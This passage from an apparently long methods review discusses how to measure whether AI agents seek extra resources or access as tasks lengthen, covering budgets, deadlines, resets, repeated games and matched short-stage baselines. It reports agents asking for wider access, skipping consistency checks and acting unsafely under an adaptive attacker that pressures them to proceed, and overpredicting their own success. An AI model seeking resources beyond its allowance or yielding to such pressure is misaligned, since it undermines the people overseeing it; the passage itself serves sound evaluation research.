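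Agents also need to estimate how much more of their budget they will use. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this separately from the ability to do the work. They let an agent attempt a task without a budget constraint and recorded the run. Then they replayed the run up to each turn, told the agent how much it had used so far, and asked it either to give a range for how much more it would need or to say that success was impossible. Because they asked after the original run, the answers did not add to what the run used.

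The tests covered five models and four kinds of task: a box-pushing puzzle, web research, software repair and managing a simulated warehouse. Some budgets were in tokens, while the warehouse had limits on money, time and storage. In all 20 combinations of model and task, the model underestimated its remaining need more often than it overestimated it. Even in the best combination, the predicted range contained the true amount only about half the time. In runs that eventually failed, the models still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget.

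An agent with this bias may not notice that its budget is too small until late in a run. A study that looks for acquisitive actions only at the start could find no difference between a tight budget and a generous one, even if the agent would readily take more once it recognized the shortage. The experimenter can check for this with the method of Lin and colleagues, by saving the agent's state when it could acquire something, asking a copy how much it expects to need, and letting the original continue without the question.

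The bias may depend on the kind of limit. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked agents how many minutes a task would take, 63% to 83% of their forecasts were too high, depending on the model. An agent could therefore think it has little time but plenty of tokens, or believe the opposite of what the experimenter intended.

### More turns with an adaptive attacker

*ForesightSafety-SAGE* provides a rare comparison of misconduct at two turn limits. Across all 180 paired scenarios, the share of unsafe episodes rose from 43.3% with a cap of four turns to 49.4% with a cap of ten. Much of the increase came from Long-Horizon Instability, a category in which agents skip consistency checks as errors build up. Unsafe episodes in that category rose from 22 of 35 to 28 of 35. In another category, Objective Drift, 22 of 35 episodes were unsafe at both caps.

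The longer episodes also contained more attacks. A second language model played the attacker and wrote a new message each turn in response to what the agent had just done. For example, if the agent paused, the attacker pressed it to proceed. Raising the cap from four turns to ten gave the attacker up to six more attempts. These extra attempts could have raised the unsafe rate even if agents would behave as safely in ten turns of ordinary work as in four.

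The agents probably could not plan for the longer episodes either, since the turn cap is not in the list of information they received. The comparison changed an enforced cutoff rather than a stated length, so it provides evidence about what happens when pressure continues but little about whether expecting a long task changes how agents behave.

Each pair also consisted of two separate runs. The reported p-value of 0.035 implies that 17 scenarios changed from safe to unsafe under the longer cap and 6 changed from unsafe to safe. Adding turns to an unsafe run cannot undo what the agent has already done, so those 6 changes must come from differences between runs or in how the judge scored them. In a separate analysis of 170 unsafe episodes, more than half of the failures began in the first two turns, when a higher cap could not have affected an agent that did not know about it.

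The experimenter could get a cleaner comparison by saving the episode's state after four turns and continuing from two copies. In one, the attacker would keep applying pressure, and in the other, the user would send six ordinary messages about the work. If unsafe behavior became more frequent only in the first copy, the added pressure would be a better explanation than the added turns.

### What changes along with the limit

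More time can make the same task easier. Suppose an agent succeeds on 60% of its attempts and can tell when it has failed. If the deadline allows four independent attempts, its chance of success rises to 97%. Retries also expose the agent to more failures, and each failure could prompt it to look for extra access.

How much extra time makes a task easier depends on the task. Ma and colleagues found that it clearly raised scores in text games, where agents had to explore, but did little for machine-learning tasks, where the first few versions of the code largely determined the result. Experimenters can limit this effect by using tasks that agents almost always complete within the shortest limit. They should identify these tasks in pilot runs, because choosing them from the results of the main experiment could select runs that went unusually well.

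A larger budget also makes resources less scarce. An agent with 36 credits for ten invoices has only slightly more than the 30 it expects to need, while one with 360 has twelve times that amount. If the second agent fills in the form for extra credits less often, it may have no use for them. An experimenter who wants to study time should change the deadline but keep the credits and tool calls fixed. A longer deadline still makes time less scarce, but keeping the credits fixed removes the most obvious reason an agent would need fewer extra credits.

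A larger budget sometimes lets an agent buy something it could not otherwise afford. The pool of computing time from the earlier example costs 30 credits, so an agent with 110 credits can buy it and an agent with 11 cannot. For a job of ten steps that cost one credit each, buying the pool would waste 20 credits whatever the budget. If the agent bought the pool more often with the larger budget, this would show that it spends money when it has it, not that it has a better reason to buy.

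An agent doesn't always use a more expensive option when its budget allows it. *EcoAgent-Bench* (Wu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) gave GPT-5.4 research questions with a price for each tool. The lowest budget was too small for the expensive research route, while the two higher budgets were large enough. The share of runs in which the model used that route rose from 0% to only 3%. The low rate at the higher budgets is better evidence of restraint than the zero at the lowest budget.

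The agent may also infer something about the task from the number. If it has ten days for ten invoices, it might conclude that the accounts are complicated or that somebody wants them checked very carefully. It might then request extra access because it expects difficulties, even though the invoices are the same. Experimenters can reduce this effect by giving a reason for the deadline that is unrelated to the work, such as the date the accountant returns from leave. Both versions would include the same explanation with a different date.

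A longer deadline doesn't necessarily make resources more valuable. Ten invoices require the same number of steps whether the agent has a day or a month, so the computing pool saves the same amount of work. The deadline matters more for resources that take time to obtain, as in Carlsmith's example of an agent with only ten minutes to finish a coding task.

Suppose the form for extra credits takes two days to process, and the agent would use the credits to check every invoice again. Filling in the form is useless with a one-day deadline but could be worthwhile with a ten-day deadline. To test whether this explains a difference in credit requests, the experimenter can also run both versions with immediate approval. If agents with the longer deadline request more credits than those with the shorter one only when approval takes two days, they are probably responding to whether the credits will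 arrive in time. If they also request more when approval is immediate, the reason could be the extra time for a second check or the apparent importance of the task.

### Assigned and realised length

The assigned length, which is the limit the experimenter sets for a run, can differ greatly from the realised length. An experimenter who reports only the assigned length could describe Fable's runs as covering a sixteenfold range, although their typical length only doubled. If Fable took no more acquisitive actions under the longer requests, this would be weak evidence about what it does in runs that last sixteen times longer. Reporting realised time, steps and any sleeping or waiting shows how much the instruction changed the runs.

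Keeping only the runs in which the agent used most of its time brings back the problems that random assignment avoids. Suppose the experimenter gives 100 agents a deadline of ten minutes and another 100 a deadline of an hour. In each group, a broken link blocks half the agents, which keep trying until the deadline, and the rest finish in eight minutes. Thirty percent of the blocked agents ask for wider access, and none of the others do, so the overall rate is 15% in both groups. Keeping only the runs that used most of their time would retain every ten-minute run but only the blocked one-hour runs, which would raise the one-hour group's rate to 30%.

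Each group then makes 15 requests, so the deadline has no effect. If the experimenter keeps only runs that used at least half the available time, all 100 runs with the ten-minute deadline qualify, because even eight minutes is more than half. With the one-hour deadline, only the 50 blocked runs qualify. The request rate appears to rise from 15% to 30%, but only because the rule removed the easy runs from the second group.

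Removing runs in which the agent slept would cause a similar problem. An agent usually sleeps after it thinks it has finished, so the remaining runs would tend to be those in which it had more difficulty. The main comparison should include every run, grouped by the limit the experimenter assigned, whatever the agent did with the time.

That comparison estimates the effect of giving agents a longer limit, not of working for longer. Dividing the difference in acquisitive actions by the difference in realised time gives the effect of working for longer only if the instruction affects acquisitive actions solely by making runs longer. But a stated deadline also changes what the agent expects from the start, which alone might lead it to request extra credits in the first minute.

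To study expectations separately, the experimenter can count acquisitive actions only over the same opening steps in both conditions, before either group could have run out of time. The same method applies to announced later stages. The two groups would still differ in how scarce they thought time was and in what they inferred about the task from the deadline.

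## Repeating episodes

An experimenter can easily observe a lot of behavior by giving the agent one batch of ten invoices after another, because this only requires running the same task again. Whether this makes the agent's task longer depends on what carries over from one batch to the next.

| What carries over | What the agent has when the second batch starts |
|---|---|
| Nothing | No record of the first batch, and the original accounts, credits and permissions |
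| Memory only | Its notes or history, but the original accounts, credits and permissions |
| Environment state only | No record of the first batch, but the accounts, credits and permissions as it left them |
| Both | Its notes or history, and everything else as it left it |

If nothing carries over between batches, repetition gives the experimenter more chances to observe an action, but the agent never has more than the current ten invoices ahead of it, even after a thousand batches. If both memory and environment state carry over, and the agent knows this, ten batches amount to one job of a hundred invoices with nine breaks. This setup has the same problems as chaining identical subtasks, including self-conditioning.

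The two middle conditions are hard to keep separate in practice. An agent without memory can leave a note in the accounting system and read it in the next batch. An agent with memory may still know a password after the experimenter has restored the original permissions.

### Ten batches of ten or one batch of a hundred

Suppose the agent gets each invoice right 99% of the time. Each invoice uses three credits on average, with a standard deviation of one, and the agent has 36 credits for every ten invoices. At the start of each episode, it can also spend 30 credits from a separate allowance on the pool of computing time, which saves one credit per invoice until the episode ends.

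| | Ten episodes of 10 invoices, full reset | One episode of 100 invoices |
|---|---|---|
| Expected mistakes | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of no mistakes | 37% | 37% |
| Most earlier invoices in the agent's history | 9 | 99 |
| Chance of running short at least once, without the pool | 25% | Almost zero |
| Number of times the agent can buy the pool | 10 | 1 |
| Gain from each purchase | −20 credits | +70 credits |

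The two arrangements contain the same number of invoices and the same expected number of mistakes. If the agent fills in the form for extra credits more often per hundred invoices in the long episode, a larger number of invoices can't be the reason. But the history, the value of the pool and the risk of a shortage all differ.

The agent runs short of credits more often in the short episodes because it can't use credits left over from one batch on another that needs more. If it kept its unspent credits and received 36 more with each batch, the chance of a shortage anywhere in the series would fall from 25% to about 3%.

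The short episodes also offer the pool ten times as often, so the experimenter should compare purchases per offer.

If access to the pool survives the reset, buying it in the first batch costs a net 20 credits in that batch and saves 10 credits in each of the other nine, so the series gains 70. An agent that cares only about the current batch should decline, while one that cares about the whole series should buy, even if it will not remember the purchase. The experimenter therefore has to tell the agent whether to maximize credits for the current batch or for the whole series.

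The first and last batches are especially useful if agents know how many batches there will be and what carries over. In the first batch, agents in all four conditions have the same history and accounts, so any systematic difference must come from what they expect to keep. In the last batch, no agent has a later batch to prepare for, so a difference probably comes from what they remember or already hold.

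### Known and unknown endings

In theory, a known ending can affect behavior all the way back to the first round. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) studies a game in which players can give up some of their own payoff to help another player. It proves that players who care only about their own payoffs should never help if everyone knows which round is last. Helping in the last round lowers a player's payoff and brings no later reward, so nobody will help then, whatever happened before. That removes any reason to help in the second-to-last round, and the same argument applies to every earlier round, whether the game has ten rounds or a thousand.

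The argument fails if there is always a chance of another round. Suppose each round leads to another with probability δ. The expected number of rounds left, including the current one, is

1 / (1 − δ)

If each round is followed by another with probability δ, the expected number of remaining rounds, counting the current one, is 10 when δ is 90% and 100 when it is 99%. It is the same in round 50 as in round 1. In a game of fixed length, the history grows as the number of remaining rounds falls, so either could explain a change in behavior. With a constant δ, the history grows while the expected number of remaining rounds stays the same. The experimenter can then vary δ to test the effect of that number separately.

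Models respond very differently to a known last round. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models. Some of the games had ten rounds, and the prompt stated that length. In these games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87% of the time in the first round, stayed above 54% through the ninth and dropped to 0% in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from nearly 100% to 57%, while GPT-5 Nano stayed below 3% throughout. Someone who saw only the last round would think Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Nano had the same disposition.

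The change can also begin earlier. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), an agent defected slightly in round nine and then made the most profitable choice for itself in the final round.

A model may react to how a game's ending is described without working out how many rounds remain. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) found that a 32-billion-parameter model cooperated more when given a continuation probability than when given a fixed number of rounds, but it did not cooperate less in the last round of the fixed-length game. Smaller models behaved the same under both descriptions.

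Hiding when a game ends changes which prediction applies. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) used games that always lasted 15 rounds, but the players did not know this. Cooperation stayed between 89% and 95% through the last round. The paper's first version compared this result with the prediction for a known ending, which is that players should never cooperate. A later version corrected the mistake, since players who think the game may continue can have good reason to cooperate.

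*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) also stops its games after at most ten periods, but it tells agents only that the number of periods is unknown. The experimenter therefore doesn't know how long agents expect a game to last.

### Using up a shared resource

GovSim is a simulation in which agents share a renewable resource, such as fish in a lake. *Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) ran it for 120 rounds, ten times the default. Five agents harvested from a pool that could hold 100 units and collapsed if it fell below 5. They could take half of a full pool each round and it would grow back. The agents used a prompting method in which each one is asked to work out from the shared situation how the group should divide the work.

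In the fishing version, these agents kept the pool full until near the end and then exhausted it. The ending was fixed and known, and leftover fish had no value, so this was the best strategy. This behavior is not evidence of a lasting tendency to take more as a task goes on, or of what the agents would do if the game continued.

The way the experimenter counts such harvests can also create a false effect of length. Suppose agents take 50 units in every round except the last, when they take all 100. They exhaust the pool whether the game lasts 12 rounds or 120. But the share of rounds with an unsustainable harvest is 8.3% in the short game and 0.8% in the long one, so the same strategy looks ten times more restrained in the long game. Comparing rounds that have the same number of rounds remaining avoids this.

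Some collapses came much earlier and had a different cause. Half the runs had ended by round 12 in a version about grazing land, and by round 28 in one about pollution. Agents usually took almost exactly the sustainable half of the pool, then took nearly everything in a single round. Yuan and colleagues traced this to a reasoning mistake in which the agents divided the whole pool among themselves instead of the sustainable half.

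Such a mistake could look like a sudden turn to greed, and a longer game gives it more chances to happen. If the chance of a collapse were the same in every round and half the runs ended within 12 rounds, only about one run in a thousand would last 120 rounds.

### A reserve that carries over

Carrying resources over can change how much an agent needs. Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026) tested this in *Same Method, Different Task* with 540 agents from three model families. Groups of four drew supplies from a shared buffer for eight periods, and each agent could request up to 36 units per period.

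In one condition, the supplies lasted only for the current period. In another, they went into a reserve that started at 50 units and lost 20 each period to operating costs. An agent whose reserve reached zero was permanently eliminated. Operating costs over eight periods totaled 160 units and the starting reserve covered 50, so an agent had to request an average of at least 13.75 units per period to survive, while agents in the first condition had no such requirement.

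Many agents requested too few supplies, and by the end, 22% of the Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents, 25% of the Llama 4 Maverick agents and 32% of the Amazon Nova Pro agents had run out. Counting every request as an acquisitive action would treat requests for supplies the agents needed to survive as evidence of power-seeking.

The requirement also depends on the length of the episode. For n periods, the average request an agent needs is

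20 − 50/n

The average request needed to avoid running out rises from 13.75 units per period over eight periods to about 19.4 over eighty. An agent that requests 15 units each period finishes eight periods with 10 left, but runs out in the tenth period of a longer episode. Keeping the requirement at 13.75 for eighty periods would require a starting reserve of 500 units, and that larger balance could itself affect the agent's behavior.

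The reserve also reduced the endgame effect. In the last period, Claude agents without a reserve requested 17.7 units more than their mid-game average, while those with one requested 6.0 more. For Llama agents, the increases were 9.2 and 0.6.

These differences do not show that the threat of removal caused the change, because the reserve condition also added arithmetic and showed agents their balance every period. Downes and colleagues propose a control with the same arithmetic and displayed balance but no removal. Their environment also did not really test sharing, since it granted every request in full and one agent's requests could not affect another's survival.

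Removing agents also distorts later averages. Suppose a quarter of the agents request 12 units per period and the rest request 17. Once the first group runs out and is removed, the average request rises from 15.75 to 17, although no agent has changed its behavior. An experimenter looking only at the survivors might conclude that individual agents request more over time.

### Replacing the history

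Memory of earlier rounds can change an agent's behavior even when the environment resets each round. *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models in four repeated games, in which players do best together by cooperating but each can gain by defecting. The agents could see between 0 and 80 previous rounds. In 18 of the 28 model-game combinations, cooperation declined as the agents saw more rounds. In the Trust Game, for example, Gemma-3-12B cooperated 51% of the time when it saw two rounds and 10% when it saw 80.

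A longer visible history contains more text and more recorded defections. To separate the two, Liu and colleagues kept the history at 80 rounds but replaced 78 of them with invented records of mutual cooperation, leaving the two most recent rounds unchanged. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models they tested. The recovery was smaller when they left in more real rounds.

The prompt covered the same number of rounds in each case, so its length can't explain the recovery. The result resembles that of Sinha and colleagues' injected-error experiment, but it may have a different cause. A record of earlier cooperation is evidence that the other player will cooperate again, so an agent could have good strategic reasons to respond to it.

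Liu and colleagues also paired an agent that could see two past rounds with one that could see 80. Both played the same game for the same number of rounds, but in the Trust Game the Llama-4-Scout agent with the shorter memory cooperated 32% of the time and its partner only 4%. With 80 rounds visible, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated 7% of the time when it wrote out its reasoning before choosing and 100% when it gave only its choice.

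These declines depended on the records the model saw and on whether it reasoned about them, not on fatigue, since its weights stay the same between rounds. After a full reset, the tenth episode should be no different from the first. If performance still falls over a series of such episodes, the experimenter should look for an incomplete reset or a change in the service that runs the model. Mixing the order of short and long episodes would keep changes in the service from affecting only one condition.

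### Specifying what survives a reset

An agent may do better in later episodes because it has learned something or simply because it has kept a useful tool. *MC-EvoBench* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separates these possibilities in the video game Minecraft. Within a chain of tasks, an agent can keep its items and its changes to the world, so if it makes a pickaxe in one stage, it can use it in the next.

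To test learning, Song and colleagues first let the agent practise on a set of source tasks. They then reset the world and its inventory and carried over only a declared artifact, such as a file of memories. The agent might remember how to make a pickaxe but would have to make another one. It could read its memory during the new task but not add to it.

The experiment compared four starting points for the same new task: no earlier experience, related experience, unrelated experience, and the related tasks practised in reverse order. The three kinds of practice had the same number of steps. If an episode ended early, the agent began another and continued until it had used all its steps, so the number of episodes could vary.

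Related experience gave no reliable benefit. On the task of making a stone shovel, agents completed 5% of the stages with related experience and 15% with none. Each condition had only five runs, and the confidence intervals for the differences between related experience and the other two kinds of practice all included zero. The agents also often failed at the first crafting steps, so they had little chance to show skills needed later. The results therefore don't rule out learning in more capable agents.

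The same kind of specification would work for the invoice job. The experimenter could save the agent's notes at the end of each batch, restore the accounts and credits, revoke any new permissions, and delete files the agent left behind. The experimenter could also give some agents notes from an unrelated job to test whether the content of the notes matters or only the fact of having notes.

Learning can also change an agent's acquisitive behavior without changing what it wants. An agent that remembers getting extra credits immediately, without having to justify the request, may ask for them more often in later batches. If permissions carry over, the agent may instead make fewer requests because it already has the access it wanted. Recording both what the agent holds at the start of each batch and what it requests helps separate these cases.

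### Why repetitions are not independent samples

A hundred episodes in one environment provide less evidence than one episode in each of a hundred environments. If the accounting system has a broken link, the agent may encounter it in every repetition, even after a full reset. The repetitions can give a precise estimate of what the agent does in that system, but they provide little evidence about what it does in others.

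Suppose the experimenter runs m episodes in each of k environments, and the correlation between two episodes in the same environment is ρ. For estimating an average across environments, these are worth about as much as the following number of independent episodes:

km / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With ten environments, ten episodes in each and a correlation of 0.5 between episodes in the same environment, the 100 episodes give about as much information as 18 independent ones. Adding more episodes in the same ten environments could never raise this above 20. Song and colleagues ran their learning tests with five random seeds for the agent but only one world seed, so their intervals reflect differences between runs in that world, not between worlds.

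When memory carries over, the rounds of a single game also depend on each other. An early defection can lead to retaliation for hundreds of rounds. In one of Liu and colleagues' games, GPT-OSS-120B with 40 rounds visible cooperated 34% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 47 percentage points across three runs. One run with almost constant cooperation and two with almost none would produce these figures. The three runs contained about 1,500 rounds, but they count as only three observations for estimating how often such games end up cooperative.

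## Comparing long runs with matched short stages

Short episodes that start from a reset can also provide a baseline for a long run. The experimenter tests an agent on each stage of a task separately, calculates how often it should complete all of them in a row, and compares this prediction with how often it completes the full run. *Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) develops this comparison into a general method for telling whether a long task is harder than the agent's results on the separate stages would suggest.

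### The horizon residual

The experimenter first divides the task into stages and runs the agent on each one from a declared checkpoint. The checkpoint specifies the state of the environment, the history the agent can see, the information it receives and its budget for the stage. The model, prompt, tools, memory and surrounding software stay the same as in the full run. Each stage's success rate assumes that the earlier stages are complete, so multiplying the rates gives the product baseline for the whole task. The horizon residual is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two success rates:

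residual = ln(predicted success / observed success)

Peng and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that has to make four repairs and succeeds at each one 80% of the time when started from a checkpoint. The predicted success rate for the full task is 0.8^4, or 41%. If the agent completes all four repairs in only 10% of full runs, the residual is ln(0.41/0.10), or about 1.41, so the predicted rate is about four times the observed one. Ordinary compounding accounts for 39 points of the 70-point gap between 80% for one repair and 10% for all four.

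A positive residual means the agent does worse in the full run than the short stages predict. Its earlier edits may have damaged the code, or the long history may distract it. But the short stages may also have been easier for reasons unrelated to length, such as clearer instructions or a fresh budget. A residual near zero means the prediction and the result agree, which can also happen when two effects cancel out, for example if the agent learns its way around the code while its mistakes accumulate. A negative residual means the full run went better than predicted. The agent may have recovered from errors or used feedback from one stage in the next. However, selective grading alone could explain the residual of about −0.59 in the 20-subtask chains of Wan and colleagues.

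The experimenter can also split the residual by stage. For each stage, they divide the success rate from the checkpoint by the success rate in full runs that passed every earlier stage, then take the logarithm. These terms add up to the residual. If the four repairs succeed 65%, 49%, 44% and 72% of the time in the full run, the terms are about 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1. The third repair contributes most, but the cause could still be a careless edit during the first repair that did no harm until the third.

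Few runs may be left to estimate the later terms. In 15 preliminary runs of *HospitalBench* (2026), which tests embodied agents on chains of hospital chores, 8 passed the first unguided subtask, 4 passed the next, and 2 passed the one after that. Both also passed the last subtask, but a 100% success rate from two runs is little evidence of the true rate.

Low success in the full run also makes the total residual imprecise. With 50 runs of each repair and 50 of the full task, the 95% interval around 1.41 is roughly 0.5 to 2.3, if all the runs are independent. About nine tenths of the variance comes from the full runs, because only five of them succeed, so extra full runs would narrow the interval most.

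Grading errors can also shift the residual. For example, a grader might wrongly reject 5% of correct work. If it grades each of four short stages but grades the full run only once, at the end, its errors lower the prediction four times and the observed rate once. This moves the residual by about −0.15. Peng and colleagues cite an audit in which a reviewing model disagreed with handwritten tests on 1.4% of runs and with tests inherited from existing software projects on 32.4%.

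Two reasonable ways of choosing stages or checkpoints could give residuals with opposite signs. Peng and colleagues therefore recommend fixing these choices and calculating the prediction before the full run, and repeating the calculation under several acceptable choices. They also note that simple multiplication fails if an agent can return to a failed stage or complete the task by several routes. The experimenter then needs to simulate how the agent moves between states. None of the nine earlier studies they reviewed combined all the parts of the method.

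### ChainSWE

One of those studies, *CHAINSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026), has most of what this comparison needs. It arranges 304 real software bugs from 54 Python projects in 100 chains, nearly all of them three bugs long. The bugs in a chain affect overlapping code and appear in the order in which developers originally fixed them. Seven models attempted the chains in three modes, each with three ways of managing the model's context. The table gives averages over all 21 combinations of model and context management.

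| Mode | Earlier fixes in the code | Conversation | Bugs fixed | Chains with every bug fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | The developers' | New for each bug | 58.9% | 20.0% |
| Sequential | The agent's own | New for each bug | 36.5% | 17.0% |
| Sequential with memory | The agent's own | Continues from earlier bugs | 36.9% | 16.7% |

An oracle state is a correct starting state that the experimenter supplies in place of the one the agent produced. The oracle mode and one of the two sequential modes start a new conversation for each bug, so the difference between their scores comes from the code the agent inherits. In the other sequential mode, the agent also keeps its transcript. Agents scored 22 percentage points lower on average when they inherited their own code, and keeping the transcript made almost no further difference. GPT-5.5 did improve when it kept the transcript, from 42.2%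 to 46.8%.

GPT-5.5 fixed 61% of first bugs, 70% of second bugs and 76% of third bugs when it started from oracle states, so later bugs were not harder in themselves. In sequential mode, it fixed 63%, 41% and 28%.

The last column of the table suggests that the effect of length is smaller than it looks. In oracle mode, the agent attempts each bug separately, so the share of chains in which it fixes every bug estimates the product baseline. That share is 20.0%, and the observed rate in sequential mode is 17.0%, so the residual is ln(20.0/17.0), or about 0.16.

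The two results are compatible because the residual counts only full success, which a chain cannot achieve after a failed fix, while per-bug accuracy also counts the bugs that come after a failure. In sequential mode, GPT-5.5 fixed every bug in about 23% of chains and the third bug in 28%. It therefore fixed the third bug after an earlier failure in only about 5% of chains, although at least 59% contained an earlier failure. Most of the drop in accuracy in ChainSWE therefore seems to follow failed fixes, and there is little sign that earlier successes make the next bug harder.

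Some of the failures in long runs come from how the tests are connected. In one chain from the MONAI project, the developers' first fix changed five files, but the agent changed only the two that the issue mentioned. A later test then failed even though the agent had changed the right file correctly. One omission can therefore count as two failed bug fixes.

The baseline has to be calculated separately for each chain before averaging. Multiplying GPT-5.5's average success rates at the three positions gives 33%, but the model fixed every bug from oracle states in only about 24% of chains. This difference may arise because Jin and colleagues kept only chains in which another model had fixed more than half the bugs from oracle states, which would leave many chains with two easy bugs and one hard one.

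Jin and colleagues also examined 663 failures on second and third bugs in sequential mode and found that the same model had fixed the bug from an oracle state in 318 of them. They attribute these failures to the inherited code, but some could be due to chance. If an agent has a 70% chance of fixing a bug from any starting state, it will fix the bug in one mode in 70% of the cases where it fails in the other. The lower average success rate in sequential mode is better evidence that inherited code does harm.

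### SWE-Milestone

In *SWE-Milestone*, Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026) make a similar comparison over longer sequences of work. They reconstructed 98 milestones, each a coherent piece of development, from the histories of seven software projects. Agents scored above 80% when they started each milestone from the project's official code. When they built on their own code from one milestone to the next, the best score was 38.03%, from Claude Opus 4.6. The largest drop was on scikit-learn, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 93.2% when starting from the official code and 21.1% when building on its own.

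Multiplying the independent scores would not give a product baseline, because the scores are not probabilities of success. Each score is the harmonic mean of the share of required tests that the agent fixed and the share of its changes to test results that were improvements. An agent that fixes half the required tests and breaks nothing scores 67% without completing the milestone. In the configuration that scored 38.03%, the agent fully completed only 8.5% of milestones.

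The continuous score averages over milestones, so it is not a success rate for the whole sequence either. An early mistake that the agent never repairs can lower the scores of many later milestones. To calculate a horizon residual, the experimenter would need the chance of fully completing each milestone from a compatible checkpoint and the share of continuous runs that complete them all. With 9 to 23 milestones per project, the predicted and observed completion rates could both be close to zero, which would make their ratio unstable. Even an agent with an 80% chance on each milestone would complete all 23 only 0.6% of the time. Sequences of three or four milestones would be more informative.

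A benchmark can also have no full run to compare with its prediction. *EvoArena* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports how often agents solve every version of a changing terminal task, but each version is a separate episode, so the figure is closer to a product baseline than to success in one long run.

### Resets, repairs and budgets

When the comparison leaves a residual, the experimenter can change one part of the protocol and see whether the residual changes. Each such control equalizes one factor but can disturb others.

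| Control | What it equalises | What it can disturb |
|---|---|---|
| Context reset | The history the agent sees | Loses useful information and may add fresh attempts |
| State repair | The correctness of the starting state | May reveal part of the solution |
| Equal budget per stage | The resources available for each stage | Stops the agent from moving spare resources to harder stages |
| Equal total budget | The resources available for the whole task | Makes later stages depend on earlier spending |

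How much progress an agent loses in a context reset depends on where that progress is stored. In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) restored the code from partway through successful programming runs and had an agent continue without any history. It completed 67% of tasks from a quarter of the way through, 58% from halfway and 72% from three quarters. With the same number of actions but the original code, it completed 49%, 36% and 16%. The files therefore preserved much of the earlier progress. In web research, the evidence is mostly in the conversation, so an agent loses more in a reset.

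Chen and colleagues selected tasks that the agent had solved in all three attempts, but not every failure can be attributed to the reset. They allowed the agent only as many further actions as the original successful run had taken from that point, and another successful run might need more. Letting the agent continue with its full history under the same limit would show how many of the failures come from the limit.

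A reset can also help for reasons unrelated to long histories. *When History Is Multimodal* (2026) points out that repeated resets divide one run into a series of fresh attempts. An agent that tends to get stuck on its first idea could benefit from them, as it could from retries under a longer deadline. The experimenter could check for this by allowing the same number of fresh attempts at each short stage.

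State repair removes the agent's earlier mistakes, but an oracle state can also include work the agent would otherwise have to do. In the MONAI chain, the repaired code included changes to three files that the first issue did not mention. ChainSWE's oracle states also contain the official tests for earlier bugs, which an agent could read to learn how related code should behave. Starting instead from states in which the agent's own work passed the tests reveals less to the agent, but it keeps only runs that had gone well, and such a state may not be compatible with a later checkpoint based on the developers' solution.

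The instructions for a short stage can also give the agent information it would otherwise have to discover. For example, an agent told to "update the interface" no longer has to work out that the interface needs updating. Peng and colleagues suggest testing agents both with the stages listed and with only the overall goal.

The two ways of matching budgets can give very different residuals for the same agent. Suppose each of the four repairs takes 10 tool calls with probability 80% and 30 with probability 20%. With a limit of 20 calls per repair, the agent succeeds at each one 80% of the time, so the predicted success rate for all four is 41%. If the full run has the same limit for each repair, the agent also succeeds 41% of the time and the residual is zero. If the agent can instead divide 80 calls freely across the full run, it fails only when three or more repairs take 30 calls. Its success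 rate is then 97% and the residual is about −0.9, although the agent is no better at any repair.

Equal budgets per stage are better for comparing difficulty. ChainSWE uses them, allowing at most 100 turns and 30 minutes per bug in every mode. An equal total budget is closer to ordinary work, but an agent that uses too much of it on the first repair may have too little left for the last. In a study of acquisitive actions, that shortage could lead the agent to seek more calls. Peng and colleagues recommend running both versions where possible.

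Giving agents equal limits in long runs and short stages does not guarantee that they put in equal effort. In the first half of SWE-Milestone's continuous runs, agents typically used about 17% fewer turns per milestone than when they worked on the same milestones independently, because they already knew the code. Later they used more turns, as errors accumulated.

### When a marker of failure looks like a cause

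When a model's context fills up, agent software often replaces the earlier history with a summary, which is called compaction. In *SWE-Marathon*, Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran 1,300 attempts at 20 large programming projects. With one of their agent programs, none of the 71 scored runs with compaction passed, compared with 8.9% of those without it.

Chance is unlikely to explain why none of the 71 runs passed. If each had an independent 8.9% chance of passing, the probability of all 71 failing would be about 0.1%. But compaction happens only after a run has used a lot of context, and stuck agents use more context. On one of the projects, failed runs used about four times as many tokens as successful ones. If all 71 agents were already hopelessly stuck when their contexts filled up, none would have passed even with a perfect summary.

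Measuring the effect of compaction itself requires continuing from the same state with and without it. Min, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations*, at 197 points where the software had summarised the history of an agent working in simulated everyday apps. From each point, they ran nine continuations with the history as it was before compaction and nine with the summary, and allowed no further compaction in either set.

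In runs that had originally failed, 43 of the 67 summaries left the success rate unchanged, 20 lowered it and 4 raised it. In runs that had originally succeeded, 27 of 130 summaries lowered it. Compaction can therefore lower the success rate, but most summaries in the failed runs had no measurable effect. The tasks differed from those in SWE-Marathon, so the experiment doesn't establish what happened in the 71 runs there.

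Assigning compaction at the start also avoids the problem, and ChainSWE did this in one of its configurations. In sequential mode, agents whose software summarised long histories fixed 20.6% of third bugs, compared with 27.7% for agents that kept the full history. The summarising agents fixed slightly more of the first bugs, 60.0% compared with 57.1%.

Comparing groups of states can mislead even when the continuations are matched. In *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, Min, Wu and colleagues (2026) counted how many of an agent's next few actions were blocked by the environment or repeated earlier actions. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) reanalysed the data in *Does an Agent's History Tell You When Compaction Will Hurt?* to see what predicted harm. Compaction seemed to add about 0.22 fewer such actions over the next three when an agent had already made real changes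 to the apps than when it had not. But the agents that had made changes had also been running longer. After adjustment for the task, the number of earlier steps and whether this was the first compaction, the difference was almost zero.

### From success to acquisitive actions

The same comparison could test whether agents acquire more in a long run than their behavior in short stages predicts. The experimenter would start each stage from a checkpoint, measure the average number of acquisitive actions in it, and compare the sum of these averages with the average for the full run. The averages can be added even when the stages are not independent. For example, if an agent fills in the form for extra credits an average of 0.05 times per stage, the predicted average for a four-stage run is 0.2.

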